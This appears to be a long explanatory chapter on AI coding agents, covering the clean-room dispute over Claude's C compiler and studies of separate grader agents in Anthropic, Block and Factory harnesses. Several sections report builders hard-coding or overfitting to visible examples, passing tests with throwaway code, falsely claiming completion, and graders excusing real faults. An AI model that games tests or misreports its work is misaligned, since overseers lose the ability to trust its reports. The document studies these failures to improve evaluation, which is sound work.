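The same distinction is behind a dispute over Anthropic's C compiler. Carlini called it a "clean-room implementation", explaining that Claude had no internet access at any point during development. Ars Technica, in *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026), called this description "somewhat misleading". The term traditionally means that the people writing the new program have never seen the original's code, but Claude's training data almost certainly included GCC and Clang.

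InfoQ (2026) quotes a critic who objected that the agents had trained "on the same code they were asked to reproduce". A Hacker News commenter described the project as a brute-force attempt to "decompress fuzzily stored knowledge" in the model.

On Modular's website, Lattner accepts much of the factual claim. He says that Claude "effectively translated large swaths" of LLVM and GCC into Rust, and notes that the compiler's internal instructions include names familiar from LLVM, such as GetElementPtr. But he finds it ridiculous to criticise the compiler for drawing on earlier work, since he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang.

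The critics are right that "clean-room" is the wrong term. Lattner's comparison is a good argument that learning from GCC is legitimate, but a programmer who had studied GCC's code couldn't work on a clean-room replacement for it either. Carlini's statement supports only the claim that the agents didn't look anything up online.

The claim that the agents merely decompressed GCC is much weaker. Earlier Claude models had presumably trained on GCC and LLVM too, yet Carlini found that they couldn't produce a compiler that handled large projects, so remembering these compilers evidently wasn't enough. Opus 4.6, the model he used, also showed little copying on E2E-SWE, where its highest overlap was 33%. The low overlap is only indirect evidence, because GCC and LLVM are far more famous than most E2E-SWE projects. A text comparison would also miss C or C++ code that the agents had translated into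 Rust.

A similar dispute arose in March 2026 over chardet, a Python library that detects a text's character encoding. Its maintainer had Claude Code rewrite it, and Willison discusses whether the result counts as a clean-room version. The maintainer had worked with the original for more than a decade, Claude had probably trained on it, and Claude Code consulted one of its files during the rewrite. Willison thinks the case is hard to resolve with confidence. Both versions are in Python, so a comparison like the one in E2E-SWE could at least find copied passages, but it would miss logic that Claude remembered and wrote differently.

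## Setting up a separate grader agent

A builder that can't see the hidden tests has to judge when the software is finished, and it often stops too early. One remedy is to add a grader agent to the harness. Anthropic has published a detailed account of such a harness, including the versions that failed.

### Finished according to the builder

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) measured how far a builder's results during development can differ from what it delivers. In each task, the builder makes an agent with one recurring job, such as translating scientific PDFs and displaying each translation beside the original.

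The benchmark has 25 tasks. In ten, the builder starts from written requirements and an empty folder. In another ten, it adds features to an existing agent, such as OpenHands, and in the last five it tries to raise a working agent's score on an established benchmark. For the first twenty tasks, the builder gets two example cases and can submit its work several times to see how it does on them. The researchers then freeze the software and run it on six hidden cases, which also test requirements the documents state but the examples leave out. For instance, one translation example asks for Simplified Chinese, while a hidden case asks for Japanese and includes a paragraph that spans two pages. A language model grades each result from 0 to 100 against the requirements, and software that crashes or produces no usable output gets zero.

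These are the average scores of five models in the Codex harness. The last column shows what percentage of the remaining gap to a perfect benchmark score the builder closed. Negative values mean the builder made the agent worse.

| Builder | New agents | Added features | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.1 | 31.6 | −4.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.1 | 14.0 | −7.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7 | 23.9 | 4.7% |
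| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 31.6 | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.9% |

The table probably understates what the strongest current models can do, because its five models don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which did best on Zero2Repo. The reasons for the low scores are more useful here than the scores.

Builders often fitted their software to the examples. Eleven of the new agents scored at least 90 on the examples by the end of development but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One of the eleven builders had hard-coded its two examples. On a benchmark of everyday productivity tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote instructions for each type of task it could see and chose between them by keyword. This raised the agent's score by 59.4 points on the visible tasks and lowered it by 15.1 on the hidden ones.

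Much of the code also looked complete but did not work when it ran. Wang and colleagues traced 270 runs of the new agents on hidden cases, and 157 (58%) produced nothing to grade, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time. A model that read the source code without running it could not identify the failures. Its scores averaged 44.2 out of 100 for agents that scored zero on the hidden cases and 45.8 for the others, excluding agents built by Qwen3.6, the weakest builder.

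Finally, in 6 of the 42 final reports on new agents and 3 of the 19 on benchmark improvements, or about 15% overall, builders claimed to have finished when their own records contradicted them. This share may seem low given the scores because it excludes mistaken claims that matched the records. For example, a builder that scores 95 on the examples and declares its agent ready isn't counted, even if the agent then fails every hidden case. The records never contradicted a report that admitted a partial failure, so an admission of failure seems more trustworthy than a claim of success.

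Telling the builder to test its work more thoroughly would be simpler than adding a second agent. Wang and colleagues tried this on two tasks, with three builds for each version of the instructions. They asked the builder to invent at least six varied cases and run its agent on them. The average score on PDF translation rose from 39.2 to 48.9, but with so few builds the standard error of that difference is about 11 points. On a task that turns documents into slides, the average rose only from 29.6 to 31.2.

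They did not try a separate grader, but their results suggest that a separate grader should run the software, use inputs the builder hasn't tried, and give little weight to the builder's report. Even then, the builder may not fix what the grader finds. In eight of DeepSeek V4 Pro's ten attempts to add features, the feedback during development identified a violated requirement, and the finished software still violated it.

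### From one sentence to a list of checks

In *Harness design for long-running application development*, Rajasekaran (2026), the Anthropic engineer behind the retro game maker mentioned earlier, describes a harness with a planner, a builder and a grader. The idea came from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces outputs such as images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The harness borrows only this division of roles, and the agents are not trained against each other.

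The planner turns a prompt of one to four sentences into a specification that describes the product and its broad technical design but leaves the details to the builder. Rajasekaran worried that a wrong technical decision at this stage would affect everything the builder did afterwards. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026) reports that this had happened in an earlier Anthropic harness, which could list hundreds of features in advance and so commit later sessions to mistaken design decisions.

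AgentSWE provides some independent support for leaving the details open. When Wang and colleagues gave the builder a prescribed internal design for the slide-making agent, its average score fell from 29.6 to 7.4. But the same kind of instruction made no difference to PDF translation. Each average again comes from three builds.

A broad specification gives the grader little to check against. In the first version of Rajasekaran's harness, the builder therefore works in stages, and before each stage it proposes what it will build and how to verify that it works. The grader reviews the proposal, and Prabaker and Wilson say that it challenges excessive scope, weak tests and missing edge cases. The two agents exchange files until they agree, and the builder starts to write code only after that.

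The agreed criteria can be very specific. The stage for the game maker's level editor had 27, including one that the rectangle tool must fill the whole area the user drags across. For a calendar, a criterion might state that a monthly event on the 31st skips February. Without it, the builder and the grader could choose different sensible rules, and the grader might reject correct code. But the criterion is still only a guess about what the user wants, as is the planner's specification.

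The builder also has the exact criteria the grader will check. It could write code that satisfies those 27 criteria and little more, as the AgentSWE builders did with their two examples, although 27 criteria are much harder to satisfy with a shortcut. Factory keeps its validator's test cases from the builder to prevent such shortcuts.

### What the grader looks at

The builder adds one feature at a time, reviews its own work and then hands it to the grader. The grader uses Playwright, software that lets a program control a web browser, to click through the running application as a user would. It also sends requests directly to the server and checks what the application has stored in its database.

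The grader then scores the stage on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each criterion has a minimum score, and the stage fails if it falls below any of them. For example, a calendar that looks excellent but loses appointments might score 9, 3, 9 and 8 out of 10. It would fail if the minimum for functionality were 6, even though its average is 7.25. The builder then gets the grader's list of faults.

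Using the application reveals faults that other checks miss. In the game maker, the server had one address for reordering animation frames, which ended in "reorder", and a general pattern for addresses ending in a frame number. The general pattern came first in the code, so the server tried to read "reorder" as a number and returned an error. Prabaker and Wilson say the code had passed its unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately.

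The grader also read the source code. It found that pressing the delete key did nothing to certain objects in the level editor, traced the fault to line 892 of a file, and proposed a corrected condition. AgentSWE's results suggest that reading code alone would be a poor way to decide whether an application works, but here it helped the grader find the cause of a fault it had already seen in the running application.

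It is less clear how much of this diagnosis the grader should do. In the talk, Prabaker says the grader should identify the defect and leave the builder to find its cause, but the delete-key report also included the cause. A precise diagnosis can save the builder time, but a wrong one might lead it to change working code.

The Anthropic team also tried showing the grader the full record of the builder's reasoning and actions, but preferred a structured handover. A grader that reads the builder's reasoning loses some of the advantage of a fresh start. Both agents get the original specification again at intervals, so that neither drifts from what the planner described.

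### Turning taste into criteria

Rajasekaran first tried separate graders on the design of web pages, where builders' praise for their own mediocre work was most obvious. A model can't answer "Is this design beautiful?" consistently, so Rajasekaran wrote four criteria that gave it something more definite to judge:

- **Design quality:** whether colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole.
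- **Originality:** whether a human designer would recognise deliberate choices instead of templates and defaults.
- **Craft:** whether the spacing, contrast and hierarchy of text are technically sound.
- **Functionality:** whether users can understand the page and complete tasks without guessing.

Claude already did well on craft and functionality, so the other two criteria had more weight. The criteria also explicitly penalised typical signs of AI-generated design, such as purple gradients over white cards.

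The grader still needs examples of high and low scores. Rajasekaran's prompt included example designs with detailed score breakdowns, which brought the grader's judgements closer to the engineer's and reduced drift between rounds. Prabaker and Wilson also mention reference websites. They say the aim is to correct weaknesses that recur across projects, so a team doesn't have to start again for each new web application. Other kinds of software would need their own examples, and scores from different products are not very comparable.

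Phrases in the criteria such as "the best designs are museum quality" pushed the pages towards one particular look. The builder was also given the criteria, and its first version was noticeably better than a page made without them, even before a grader had seen it. Some of the improvement therefore doesn't require a grader, so a fair comparison of builds with and without one would give both builders the same criteria.

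The grader reviewed each page over 5 to 15 rounds, and runs took up to four hours. Its scores generally rose and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. The scores evidently didn't fully match Rajasekaran's preferences, so it makes sense to keep every version.

After each round, the builder could refine the design or start again. When building a website for a Dutch art museum, it worked on a tidy dark page for nine rounds, then replaced it in the tenth with a three-dimensional gallery where visitors walk through doorways from room to room. Prabaker and Wilson report that in their experiments with Claude Opus 4.6, the grader could ask for a fresh start, and agents were surprisingly willing to discard a lot of work when their scores stopped improving.

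### A game maker for $9 and for $200

For the game maker, Rajasekaran gave the same one-sentence prompt to a single agent and to the three-agent harness, both running Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9. The harness took six hours and cost $200.

The single agent's application looked plausible at first, with editors for levels and for sprites (the small images that represent characters and objects). In play mode, the characters appeared but did not respond to the keyboard. The code that defined them was not properly connected to the code that ran the game, and nothing on the screen showed where the fault was.

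The harness produced a game that Rajasekaran could play. Its planner had turned the one-sentence prompt into 16 features, including animation, sound and an AI assistant for designing levels, spread over ten stages. But a character that jumped onto a platform overlapped with it, and one AI-made level had a wall too high to jump over. Like the single agent's version, the application didn't make clear that users had to create sprites before they could fill a level.

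Play mode is a fair basis for comparing the two versions, because a game maker that can't run a game fails at its main purpose. However, there was only one run of each, and the second had a planner and far more time as well as a grader. A single agent with another hour and an instruction to play its own game might have noticed that the keys did nothing. Prabaker calls the harness an expensive experiment and doesn't recommend it as an efficient default.

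### Graders that excused real faults

The game maker's grader needed several rounds of changes to its instructions before it worked as well as it did. Rajasekaran calls Claude a poor tester "out of the box". Early graders found real faults, decided they were minor, and approved the work. Prabaker and Wilson describe early versions that found bugs but postponed the repairs. The graders also tended to test superficially, so they missed subtle faults that appear only when a user does something unusual.

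Rajasekaran fixed this by reading the graders' logs, looking for verdicts that a person would disagree with, and changing the instructions to prevent similar mistakes. Prabaker recommends reading the complete record, because an agent may mention a mistake in its summary but leave out why it seemed reasonable. He compares an agent using a browser to a person who opens their eyes now and then, sees a still picture, and closes them before acting. A grader that works this way could easily miss a fault that shows only in motion, such as a character that flickers as it moves.

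Even after these changes, the grader missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in features several menus deep. A handful of builds is too few to measure its error rate.

### Grading only at the end

A harness contains assumptions about what the model can't do by itself, and Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that these go out of date as models improve. An earlier harness, for example, regularly cleared the builder's session and started a new agent with notes from the old one, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish hastily as it neared the limit on how much text it could take in. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets. (InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* describes them as part of the three-agent design, which is out of date even for the game maker.)

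Rajasekaran first tried to simplify the harness by removing many parts at once. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered, so Rajasekaran switched to removing one at a time. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, which could work coherently for more than two hours without dividing the job into stages, so Rajasekaran removed the stages and had the grader wait until the builder had finished the whole application. The planner stayed because without it the builder started coding immediately and produced an application with fewer features.

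Whether to grade less often depends on the model. The game maker was close to the limit of what Opus 4.5 could build alone, and the grader found significant faults throughout the build. Opus 4.6 could handle many of the same tasks reliably, so the grader was an unnecessary expense for those, though it still helped with the harder parts of an application. This is an engineer's judgement from a small number of builds, and stronger models may now need a grader for even fewer tasks.

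Late grading can also make mistakes harder to fix. If a calendar app stores repeating events badly, the builder can easily change that at first, but it may have to rewrite much more code once reminders and shared calendars depend on it.

Rajasekaran tested the simplified harness with a one-line request for a fully featured digital audio workstation, a program for composing, recording and mixing music, that would run in a browser. The grader assessed the whole application each time, and its findings led to two further rounds of building:

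| Step | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| First grading | 8.8 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second grading | 6.8 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 min | $5.88 |
| Third grading | 9.6 min | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 h 50 min | $124.70 |

In the first round, the grader praised the design and the built-in AI assistant but found that several central features were display-only. Users couldn't move audio clips along the timeline, the instruments had no on-screen controls, and the effects had no graphical editors. The specification had explicitly asked for these features.

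In the second round, the grader found that the record button switched on and off but captured nothing from the microphone. Users couldn't split clips or resize them by dragging their edges. The effects still had number sliders instead of graphs, a fault the grader had already reported and another hour of building had not fully fixed. Rajasekaran doesn't say what the grader found in the third round.

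The grader's three sessions cost only $10.39, or 8% of the total, but the two rounds of building that followed its reports cost another $42.77. Together, grading and repairs made up 43% of the total cost.

The finished program had a working timeline, mixer and playback controls, and Rajasekaran made a short piece of music by giving instructions to its AI assistant. The program was far from a professional tool. Prabaker and Wilson say that listeners thought the application was well developed but the music was poor. Claude could set the tempo, write a melody and build a drum track, but it couldn't hear the result, so its feedback was little help with the music.

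Wilson thinks the full setup is mainly suited to new projects. In an existing product, the grader would need to know the product's conventions, and Prabaker suggests having the grader record the product's current state before the builder changes anything.

### Block's coach and player

A few months before Rajasekaran's account, *Adversarial Cooperation In Code Synthesis* (2025), from the payments company Block, described a simpler arrangement in which the builder is called the "player" and the grader the "coach". A person writes about a page of requirements, and both agents work from it throughout, with no planner or negotiation. The player has no part in setting the standard the coach applies, but the person has to do the work that Anthropic's planner does.

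Block also replaces both agents with fresh ones on every turn, whereas Rajasekaran's builder worked in one long session. The new player gets the requirements and the coach's latest comments, and the new coach starts without an earlier verdict that could bias its review. The run ends when the coach approves the software or the agents reach a limit, typically ten turns. Block believes that a task that runs out of turns is usually too complex for the method, but a run could also reach the limit because the coach is too strict or raises different objections each time.

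The central rule is that the coach ignores the player's report of success. In one test, the player said it had built a complete online calculator service that met every requirement. The coach found that the service didn't force users onto encrypted connections, ignored a setting for rounding, and left two addresses open to people who hadn't logged in. But the coach couldn't install the software packages needed to check that the whole program compiled, so it checked only the syntax. It also offered to accept a note explaining why the two addresses were open, which is lenient if the requirements allow no exceptions.

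Block had its system, g3, and five other coding tools each build a program for browsing a code project's history in a terminal. A tester gave g3 5 out of 5. Goose, Block's existing agent, got 4.5 because it occasionally crashed, and the other four got between 1 and 3. But g3 took about three hours, while Goose took about seven minutes. Each tool built the program only once, the tools didn't all use the same model, and Block was evaluating its own products.

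Block also ran g3 without passing the coach's comments to the player. The player improved its program over four rounds and claimed to have tested everything, but the program couldn't load a code project. This is better evidence that the coach's feedback helps than the comparison with other tools, because only the feedback changed. But it was a single run, and bad luck may explain part of the difference, since Goose produced a mostly working program without a coach.

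The coach was less useful for an iPhone app because agents were poor at operating the simulated phone it ran on. People had to step in far more often to finish that app than for a desktop program Block had built the same way.

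## Measuring what a separate grader adds

Rajasekaran's harness produced a better game maker than a single agent did, but it also had a planner and a much larger budget, so the result doesn't show how much the grader contributed. A fair comparison would give the same model the same tasks and budget, with and without a separate grader, and score both results on tests that neither the builder nor the grader has seen. It would also repeat each run, because scores vary by chance from run to run.

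*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes ablation, the standard method, in which the evaluator removes one component, keeps everything else fixed, and reruns the evaluation. The result of even a clean ablation applies only to the configuration tested, so a grader that helps one model may do nothing for another.

### Factory's three roles

In August 2026, Luan published a comparison that meets some of these conditions. It covers 24 ProgramBench tasks and three models, all in Factory's own harness, Droid. In one version, a single agent built the program, checked its own work and decided when to stop. In the other, the same model played three roles:

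- The validator (the grader) studied the reference program and wrote a set of weighted test cases before anyone wrote code. It then ran those cases on each new version.
- The implementer (the builder) wrote the program. It could run the reference program as often as it liked, but never saw the test cases or their raw results.
- The orchestrator reviewed the validator's findings, threw out invalid ones, told the implementer what to work on, and decided when the program was ready.

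For gdal, the map-data tool, the validator wrote hundreds of cases. One draws contour lines at heights of 120, 150 and 180. The validator's rules required a byte-for-byte match in the printed output, the error messages and every file the command created or changed. The only two exceptions were a memory address and a date that the reference program doesn't reproduce consistently. The validator could add cases later, but it couldn't weaken one to suit what the implementer had built.

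The implementer received the failures in groups. One instruction listed about 60 missing or incomplete commands, including "all 11 grid methods", with the approximate weight of each group but without the test inputs. Factory hid the test cases because an implementer that knows them may work only towards passing them. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes agents that did this. When the agents could use the tests during the build, they passed them with throwaway demonstration code and left the library the user had requested unused or missing. Without the tests, they built too little of the library, so an implementer that can't see the test cases still needs to be told what is missing.

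### The gains and the falls

The benchmark's hidden tests scored each finished program once. The medians below are pass fractions, in per cent, and the last column gives the median of the task-by-task gains:

| Model | Tasks with two full scores | Single agent | Three roles | Median gain per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 24 | 56.7 | 89.3 | 26.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 20 | 45.1 | 75.4 | 17.2 |
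| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 | 48.6 | 66.2 | 7.3 |

The three roles did better in 62 of these 65 comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol's median rose by 17.6 points, but its gain on a typical task was less than half as large.

All three falls were with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score dropped from 43.5 to 20.6 on lnav, a viewer for log files, from 61.9 to 56.7 on tree-sitter, and from 29.7 to 29.4 on duckdb. The table also leaves out a fall by Kimi K3 on cppcheck. The evaluation of Kimi K3's single-agent program timed out after the program had passed 11.9% of all the tests, while the three-role version passed 4.1%.

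Each combination of task, model and version had only one run, so some of these differences are luck. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol twice on each of 30 random ProgramBench tasks, and two runs of the same setup differed by about 7 points on average. By that standard, the falls on tree-sitter and duckdb could easily be luck, but the fall on lnav and most of Fable 5's gains are harder to explain that way.

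Three of the 144 runs, all using the three-role system, have no score because they were interrupted and Factory didn't repeat them before publication. Evaluations of five other programs hung or timed out, including Kimi K3's three-role versions of ast-grep and delta. If the partial scores count and the program with no graded tests gets zero, Kimi K3's three-role median falls only from 75.4 to 73.5, so missing or incomplete scores don't explain its gain.

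Safety blocks stopped Fable 5 on six tasks, so Luan used Claude Opus for those tasks in both versions. Each comparison is still between two runs of the same model, but a quarter of the results labeled "Fable 5" come from Opus.

The choice of tasks matters more. Factory picked them by hand from the hard end of ProgramBench and dropped some candidates, in some cases because a single agent already did well on them. The median best public score was 41.9 on the chosen tasks and 89.1 on the other 176, where a grader would have much less room to help. Factory also has a commercial interest, since it is building this system into a product and ends the article with a waitlist. However, its single-agent baseline wasn't weak, since Factory's best single-agent run on each of the 24 tasks beat every score on the public leaderboard.

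### What gdal cost

Fable 5 scored 35.8 on gdal as a single agent and 90.3 with three roles. The share of the remaining gap that the three roles closed is

(90.3 − 35.8) / (100 − 35.8) ≈ 85%.

Luan opens with this example, which is favorable to the three roles. Fable 5 may have had a bad run on gdal, since Kimi K3 scored 56.8 there as a single agent despite doing worse than Fable 5 on most of the other tasks. Measured against the best single-agent score on gdal (58.5), the three roles closed 77% of the gap.

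The three-role run used 14 times as many credits as the single agent and took 197 hours instead of 15. The implementer accounted for 97% of the credits, the validator for 2%, and the orchestrator for 1%. The validator's 2% share understates what a grader adds to the cost, because the implementer spent most of its credits on work that the other two roles had requested.

Fourteen times the credits would have paid for about 14 single-agent attempts. If scores are normally distributed and two runs differ by 7 points on average, the standard deviation is about 6.2 points (7 × √π / 2). Even if the agent could always tell which of its 14 attempts was best, that attempt would score only about 1.7 standard deviations, or 10.6 points, above the average, far less than the 54.5 points that the three roles gained. Scores may vary more on gdal than on a typical task, but repeated attempts probably wouldn't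 have matched that gain.

### Would one agent have done as well if it had kept working?

Luan answers the objection about cost by arguing that money wasn't the limit. Every agent stopped because it judged its work complete, so a larger budget would not have helped.

That shows that raising the limit would have changed nothing, but not that the agent needed a separate grader to continue. The three-role system added a survey of the whole program before the build, an independent check, a list of missing features, and an orchestrator that could refuse to stop. Any of these might have kept the implementer working. Carlini's script for the C compiler told the agent to carry on whenever it stopped, but Luan didn't try this with the single agent, and Factory didn't ask it to write its own list of tests before it started.

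Lyu and colleagues tried something close to both, using OpenAI's Codex. They were mainly interested in subagents, extra builders that the main agent can start and give part of the job, so their experiment has no grader. But it does include the single-agent runs that Factory's lacks.

On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, they told a single agent to go through the reference program's commands, options and input formats before writing any code. It had to record what the program did and check every recorded behaviour before finishing. These are the mean scores and the changes in points:

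| Model | Single agent | Told to probe first | Allowed subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4 | +6.7 | +8.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5 | +0.8 | +6.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5 | −1.5 | +2.8 |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction recovered about three quarters of the average gain from subagents. It raised the cost by 50%, while subagents raised it by 275%. The instruction raised the score on atlas, a tool for managing database designs, from 47% to 75%. But the median gain was 1.3 points, so a few tasks like atlas account for most of the improvement. The same instruction didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol on four tasks in another harness. Lyu and colleagues told the agent to check every example in the specification on four NL2Repo-Bench tasks, which have no reference program, and the agent scored lower on all four.

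Telling the agent to continue can also help. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped work on atlas after an hour with 81.7% of the tests passing. It reached 91.1% when the researchers kept it going for four hours, and 91.5% when they told it to probe first instead. On solar, a compiler for the programming language Solidity, GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 66% after working for 8.4 hours with repeated instructions to continue. In Factory's experiment, the same model scored 49.5 on solar as a single agent and 74.0 with three roles. The harnesses and reasoning settings differ, and each figure comes from one run, but working longer may by itself account for much of the gain Factory found with three roles.

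But continuing the same session can stop helping. After many hours on delta, a tool for displaying differences between files, a GPT-6.1 Sol session spent its next hour checking only syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes. Six hours later, its program still passed the same tests. New sessions that started from the same code passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. A separate grader also starts without the builder's history, so some of its benefit may come from looking at the program afresh. A single agent can do this too if the harness clears its session.

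### Checking the work or planning it

Factory's validator studied the reference program before the build, so it did some of a planner's work as well as a grader's. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two roles in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, using all 200 ProgramBench tasks with three runs per task. In each setup, a lead agent running GPT-5.6 Sol could hand work to other agents at only one stage. The other agents explored the reference program before the lead wrote any code, wrote parts of the program, or tested what the lead had written.

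Exploration was the best use of the extra agents, gaining 3.8 points for each additional $100 spent across the benchmark, compared with at most 2.4 for any other arrangement. A team that used extra agents only for exploration did as well as one that used them at every stage, at half the cost. When Samway and colleagues switched the extra agents to a cheaper model, testing the lead's work made essentially no difference to the score. Adding testers beyond four brought little improvement because the extra ones learned little new about the program.

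This suggests that some of the gain in Factory's experiment came from the early survey, which the orchestrator passed on to the implementer as a list of missing features. It doesn't show that independent grading is useless, because testers in Samway and colleagues' teams could report faults but couldn't stop the lead from submitting.

### Separate review compared with self-review

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison on shorter tasks. It tested 17 ways of checking an agent's work, with seven models and up to three runs per task. The tasks came from parts of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of code repairs. In some versions, the harness made the builder check its own work again before finishing. In others, a separate critic with no memory of the build ran its own checks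 and sent its findings to the builder.

These are the average gains in percentage points, with the total cost relative to a run without extra checking:

| Who checks | Terminal-Bench | Cost | SWE-bench Verified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder, asked early to recheck | +4.8 | 1.13× | +4.1 | 1.20× |
| Builder, after the harness refuses to let it finish | +2.1 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76× | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56× |
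| Separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25× | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04× |

On Terminal-Bench, the critic gained one to five points more than an early self-check at a similar cost. On SWE-bench Verified, the best critic gained 6.6 points and the best self-check gained 6.2, so the critic's main advantage there was its lower price.

One task was to rewrite a COBOL program in Python. The program passed the builder's own checks, but the critic then tried a calculation with a negative result. The Python version wrote a minus sign that the COBOL record format had no room for. The builder confirmed the fault and fixed it, and the program then passed the final tests.

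The averages hide cases where the critic didn't help. Testing four versions of it with seven models on two sets of tasks gave 56 results, and in 11 of them the score stayed the same or fell. GLM-5.2, for instance, lost 3.4 points on SWE-bench Verified with one version. Each result comes from about 30 tasks, so small gains and losses may both be due to chance.

The experiment also used a different model for the critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, which was not one of the builders and was cheaper than most of them. A second model may notice things that the first one overlooks, so we can't tell from these results how much a second copy of the same model would help. Zhang and colleagues did come closer to equal costs than Factory, which kept the model the same but not the amount of work.

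They also ran a smaller test with 18 visual and interactive tasks that were more like open-ended requests, such as making a playable game. People who didn't know which version was which compared each result with one made without extra checking. The share who preferred the critic's version was 13.2 to 23.8 percentage points higher than the share who preferred the version without extra checking, depending on the critic's instructions. The self-check's advantage was only 2.7 points. The raters all came from one company's data team, but at least their preferences don't depend on an AI grader.

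Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, compared review by a manager agent with self-review on eight Python libraries from Commit0. The manager divided each library among several builders. The average pass rate was 60.2% when the manager reviewed the code in every round and 55.1% when the builders checked their own work. The reviewed runs took 64% longer, so the two conditions didn't involve equal effort. The manager wasn't an independent grader, because it had assigned the work, and the agents could run the tests. With only eight libraries, a large change in one could produce most of the five-point difference.

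Geng and Neubig also found that doubling a single agent's limit from 100 steps to 200 barely helped and sometimes lowered the score. They conclude that more steps don't solve the problem for a single agent. But with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agents used an average of only 84.5 steps on Commit0 under the 100-step limit, so many of them had presumably stopped before reaching it. As with Factory's reply, raising the limit is a different test from telling an agent to keep working.

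### When the grader made things worse

*TeamBench* (2026) has a cleaner ablation than any of these. It tested Gemini 3 Flash in every role on 155 tasks, removing one role at a time. Removing the grader raised the average score by 5.5 points, while the planner added 2.4 points. The full team scored only 0.5 points higher than a single agent, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.20).

The graders often approved work that failed the real tests, but that alone wouldn't make the software worse. Presumably they also used up effort or prompted harmful changes. Gemini 3 Flash is a small model by current standards, and a stronger model might grade better. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that adding a grader is harmless.

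Yang and colleagues used a single agent in ProgramBench for a similar reason. On earlier benchmarks, especially SWE-bench, multi-agent systems hadn't consistently beaten a well-tuned single agent.

### When a grader is worth its cost

After the Opus 4.6 builds, Rajasekaran at Anthropic concluded that a grader is worth paying for when a task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone. The comparisons above mostly support this. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the average gain from subagents fell from 8.8 points to 2.8 as the single agent's score rose from 56.4% to 73.5%. In Factory's experiment, Fable 5 already scored more than 93% alone on stgit and proj, and the three roles added only 3.6 and 2.1 points. The results from Samway and colleagues are an exception, since their teams gained most on easy tasks. They ran the models at a medium reasoning setting, so even the easy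 programs may have had faults that were simple to fix.

A grader that accurately lists faults also helps little if the task is too hard for the builder to fix them. On ffmpeg, Kimi K3 and Fable 5 both scored about 9% alone. With three roles, Kimi K3 reached 13% and Fable 5 reached 40%.

These considerations give a rough rule. Let p be the chance that the builder leaves an important fault when it works alone, and d the chance that the grader finds that fault and the builder repairs it. If L is the loss from leaving the fault in, r the cost of repairing it and g the cost of grading, the grader is worth paying for when

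p × d × (L − r) > g.

Suppose grading costs $10 and repairs cost $43, roughly as they did for Rajasekaran's music program, and the grader gets half of the important faults fixed. If the builder leaves such a fault 90% of the time, grading pays off when the fault would cost more than about $65. If the builder leaves one only 5% of the time, that threshold rises to about $443. The rule slightly overstates the grader's value because it ignores false reports, which can lead the builder to damage working code.

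When calculating d, a team should count only the faults that cheaper measures would miss. It can first try asking the builder to list the required behaviour before writing code, telling it to continue when it stops, and starting a new session when progress stalls. If important faults remain, the team can build a few typical programs with and without a grader, spending about the same on each version, and compare them on tests that no agent has seen.

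A grader may not need to check everything either. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a small model intervenes only at decisions where a check seems likely to help, which were 3.43% of the steps in repairs to existing code. This raised MiniMax-M2.7's success rate from 75.47% to 77.20% and the total cost by 9%. Checking every step cost much more and didn't consistently help. A team building a calendar app might similarly have the grader test repeating events and shared access, and skip the colour settings that the builder nearly always gets right. The team should measure p again whenever it changes models, since a new builder may handle repeating events without help.

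## Checking the grader's verdicts

A grader agent can approve software that doesn't work or reject software that does. Early graders at Anthropic approved builds despite faults they had found themselves, until an engineer rewrote their instructions. A team can measure how often a grader is wrong by trying it on software that people already know to be working or broken.

### False passes and false failures

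The team needs some builds that work and some with known defects. People use each build and record whether it works, without seeing the grader's verdict. The grader then judges the same builds, which gives two rates:

false-pass rate = broken builds the grader approves / all broken builds

false-failure rate = working builds the grader rejects / all working builds

The quickest way to get broken builds is to damage working ones, as the Zero2Repo researchers did to check their tests. But planted faults may be easier to spot than those agents really leave. For *WebTestBench*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead collected faults that arose as an AI built the software. They generated 100 web applications with Lovable, a commercial AI app builder, and had people try each one and record its defects. If an application had too few defects, the annotators changed the request or asked Lovable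 for more features until it had enough.

Suppose 40 of 100 builds work, and the grader passes 95% of the working builds and 20% of the broken ones. It approves 38 working builds and 12 broken ones, so an approved build works 38/50 = 76% of the time. In general, if w is the share of builds that work, s the share of working builds that the grader passes and f the false-pass rate, the share of approved builds that work is

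w × s / (w × s + (1 − w) × f).

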